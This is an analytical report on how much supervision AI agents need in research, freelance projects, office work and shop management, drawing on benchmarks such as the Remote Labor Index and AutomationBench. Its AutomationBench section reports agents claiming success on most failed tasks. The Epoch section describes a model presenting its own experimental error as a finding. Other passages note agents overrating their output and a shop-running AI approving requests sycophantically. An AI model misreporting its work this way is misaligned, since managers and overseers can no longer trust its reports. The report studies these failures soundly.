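The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. AI might therefore be able to take over some of the checking of research, even if it can't yet act on what it finds. But the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have rejected good ones too.

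We can't learn much from two papers about how often agents can do such research. Before the results came in, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. An agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time, and even one with a 75% success rate would do so one time in sixteen. The reviewers' reasons and the agents' logs are better evidence, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects and again when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex.

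The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that they are known for their position on recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced how they ran the study. They recruited collaborators who didn't all share their view and released most of the records for others to inspect. But the study had no human comparison. The original authors had taken months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved to be rejected.

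The models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers' remarks about Astra suggest that AI has since begun to contribute better ideas. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development needs this kind of open-ended research. Companies can make a lot of progress by improving results that a computer can measure, and agents that are poor at choosing research directions can still help with that.

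The study tested agents with almost no steering, so it doesn't show how much they would have needed. An experienced researcher who checked the personas agent's work after five hours might have sent it back to the methods it had skipped. If a few minutes of such advice each day were enough to produce a good paper, agents could already save researchers months of work. But if an agent needed correcting every hour, the researcher might be better off running the project herself.

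## How much supervision AI needs in other paid work

Software suits AI unusually well, because companies train their models heavily on code and computers can test much of the code that the models write. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well it performs most economically valuable work, and most of that work isn't programming. If agents need much more supervision in other jobs than in coding, present systems are further from the charter's definition than the AI companies' figures suggest.

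### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, one of the broadest tests of complete jobs. They bought finished work from freelancers, most of whom they found on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the freelancer's starting files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

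An AI agent gets the brief and the files and does the project without anyone steering it or repairing its work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
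| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The first agents failed by a wide margin. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of their deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt files in 18%. In one kind of failure, the agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

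The best score has since risen more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, according to results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better harnesses probably account for some of the rise. For its mid-2026 tests, described in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

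Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is similar to the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finish for its researchers without help, although the freelance projects are usually longer. Astra, the model that prompted the declarations of AGI, scored half as high.

A second freelancer, working from the same brief and unable to ask the client anything, would probably also fail to match the original on some projects, so the human level is probably below 100%. The index also leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or a team, which is likely to be harder for AI, and back-end programming, which is likely to be easier.

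Price matters too, since the charter refers to economic value. The projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth 1.2% of the total value, so counting dollars instead of projects would have halved its score. Failed attempts also cost money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At the same price per attempt, Fable 5.2's higher success rate would lower that to about $360.

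### Long projects are not harder

In software, agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR's time horizon depends on that pattern. The Center looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index but found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Agents can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

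The pattern might still hold within each field, since combining the fields would hide it if most quick projects came from fields where AI is weak. But an employer can't assume that an AI with a horizon of one working week on software can do any other job that takes less than a week. The employer has to find out how well the agent does each kind of work.

### Who can check the work

Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project that had typically taken a freelancer many hours. This is encouraging, because quick checking makes an unreliable agent worth using. But the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client who hires an AI doesn't have. They also only had to reach a verdict, not find every fault as someone repairing the work would.

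The Center tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened both deliverables and inspected them as a client would. It set the judge's strictness so that the judge's scores matched the human ones for four earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

For example, one brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them, but a client could not use it to decide which work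 to accept.

### Why a good deliverable can belong to a failed project

AI does much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI with tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that models were close to matching humans on such tasks, though at the time no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in their own test.

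One reason is that a client needs every part of a project to be good and all the parts to be consistent. The bathroom project called for a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures. In some of the failed projects, a house changed its appearance from one picture to the next, although each picture might have been acceptable alone.

Another reason is that an agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents not doing this, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or using it. An expert who grades a single GDPval deliverable, or a colleague who receives it, does some of that checking for the agent.

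The two tests also differ in their materials, with GDPval relying heavily on documents and the Remote Labor Index on drawings, video and sound. Since longer projects were not harder for the agents, much of the gap in results may come from the materials rather than project size.

Even an AI with a perfect score on either test would still need some supervision. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores would not imply that AI can automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and may have to tell them that it won't fit.

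### Office work

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can find out what it needs to know inside a company. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one of its tasks. A message announces that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp and asks the agent to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. To do this correctly, the agent has to:

1. pick the right deal from three customers with nearly identical names
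2. convert €120,000 to dollars at the newest of several exchange rates in a spreadsheet
3. look up the customer's current tier, because an older row gives the wrong one
4. find the email that says which team handles that tier
5. discover that the customer's parent company has an urgent support case, which means another team needs to know.

The agent works through simulated versions of 47 office programs and can't ask a person for help. A program checks the records and the emails sent, and a single error means the agent fails the task. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 53.9% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and Astra 41.4%. The top score was 68% in marketing and in operations, but only 43% in human resources.

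Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. Zapier examined the failures of some earlier models and found that a Claude Opus model had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. If an agent completes 50 out of 100 tasks and reports success on those and on 40 of the 50 it failed, its manager has to check all 90 reports of success to find the 40 that are false.

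Operating the software is no longer the main difficulty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the offline tasks of a later version of that test, far more than on AutomationBench. Stricter scoring explains some of that difference, since AutomationBench gives no credit for a task that is nearly right. But the Meridian task is hard mainly because the agent has to realise that an old email contains the rule it needs. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick also writes that in most jobs, using a computer is "just one task among many" (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

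Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, on which Astra scored 59.3%, choose their fields badly by following shares of GDP or a government list of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they prefer to test the fields where frontier models will matter most, such as chip design and finance. That makes sense for an investor, but a test of the charter's definition has to represent the economy as it is, including the work that nobody would pay a frontier model to do.

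*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence that AI is improving well beyond software. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, who judged AI on over 6,000 tasks from their own kinds of job. The gains were broad and continuous, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't extend to the drawings and videos of the Remote Labor Index.

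### Real tasks at one company

Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

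In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed this claim. Catching the mistake required knowing how the experiment worked, so checking the work took nearly the same expertise as doing it.

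Newer models also fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met the standard for employees. However, Epoch had already dropped one task from the October test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step.

### The shop in San Francisco

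Andon Labs, an AI research startup, put a version of Claude in charge of Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, and its human staff. According to Huxiu, the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. It fell behind on its rent, and the AI blindly approved requests for leave.

Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Time*, describes how the AI eventually fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI was slow to act because the staff handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory. When an agent runs for months, its harness has to drop or shorten older material, and a dropped rule has no effect until something restores it.

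These failures need different remedies. A harness could load the handbook before every decision about staff and send a reminder when the rent is due, though a reminder wouldn't help if the shop had no money left. Approving leave takes more judgement, because a manager has to compare each request with the rota and think about who will open the shop. A model that tends to agree with whoever is asking will do this badly even if it remembers every rule.

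The loss alone is weak evidence about AI. New shops often lose money while they pay for stock and fittings and look for customers, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The AI's handling of rent, leave and lateness is better evidence, because an owner who checked the accounts and the rota once a week would probably have noticed all three problems. A better experiment would open several shops with the same budget, give some of them human managers, and have a person review the AI's decisions for an hour a week in some of the others. If that hour prevented most of the losses, the AI would need only a little supervision.

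### What employers have done

Employment figures give only indirect evidence of whether companies have stopped supervising AI or moved people into supervising it. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to add staff. Huxiu also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

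Both results would make sense if AI now writes the first drafts that junior staff used to write, while companies hire experienced people to specify and check them. But the figures don't show who checks which work, and other explanations are possible. Growing companies may be more willing to invest in AI, and young people are usually the first to suffer when hiring slows for any reason.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is a small number, since US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Companies also have a reason to cite AI, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. The count also doesn't show how much supervision the AI needs, since a company that cuts ten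 jobs may have asked two of the remaining employees to check the AI's work.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They found that people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of these fewer than half of the workers use it. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". The large differences in use among people doing nearly the same work suggest that habit, access and trust limit adoption, as well as the models' abilities.

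### Missing ability or missing trust

People could be supervising AI because it makes too many mistakes, or for reasons that would apply even to a flawless system. Companies also supervise competent employees. Editors read experienced reporters' copy, auditors check accountants' figures, and many firms require two signatures on a large payment. If an AI's advice ruins a client, the client can't usefully sue the AI, so a company wants a named person to approve the advice first. An AI agent may also need a person because nobody has given it a password or permission to spend money.

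The tests partly separate these explanations because they remove most obstacles unrelated to ability. In AutomationBench, the agent has access to every program, nobody has to trust it, and its mistakes don't harm real customers. The best models still fail at almost half the tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs and files, so the agents had the information they needed. Current systems therefore lack abilities that much paid work requires, and changing liability law would not fix that.

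Even so, supervision may not disappear along with the failures. The trust explanation is about what happens after AI becomes good enough, and AI has reached that point in few kinds of work.

A company could find out which explanation applies by recording how often its reviewers change the AI's work, and by planting some known mistakes to check that the reviewers are paying attention. If they caught the planted mistakes but almost never found others, the company would be continuing the reviews for reasons other than the AI's ability. If they were still correcting a third of the work, the AI's lack of ability would be the obvious explanation. The company should also record the same figures for its employees. The charter's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, and we call people autonomous even though somebody looks over their work, so an AI that needed no more checking than a good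 employee should meet that part of the definition.

It would also help to compare cases in which only one thing changes. If an insurer agreed to cover an AI's mistakes and companies using the same model then checked its work much less, liability must have been what kept them checking. If they checked less only when a better model came out, with the same insurance and rules, the reason was the old model's mistakes. Epoch's basic charts are a small example of the second case, since Epoch began to hand over the work once a model could usually do it. But a bad chart does Epoch very little harm, and a hospital or a bank might go on checking an equally reliable model for years.
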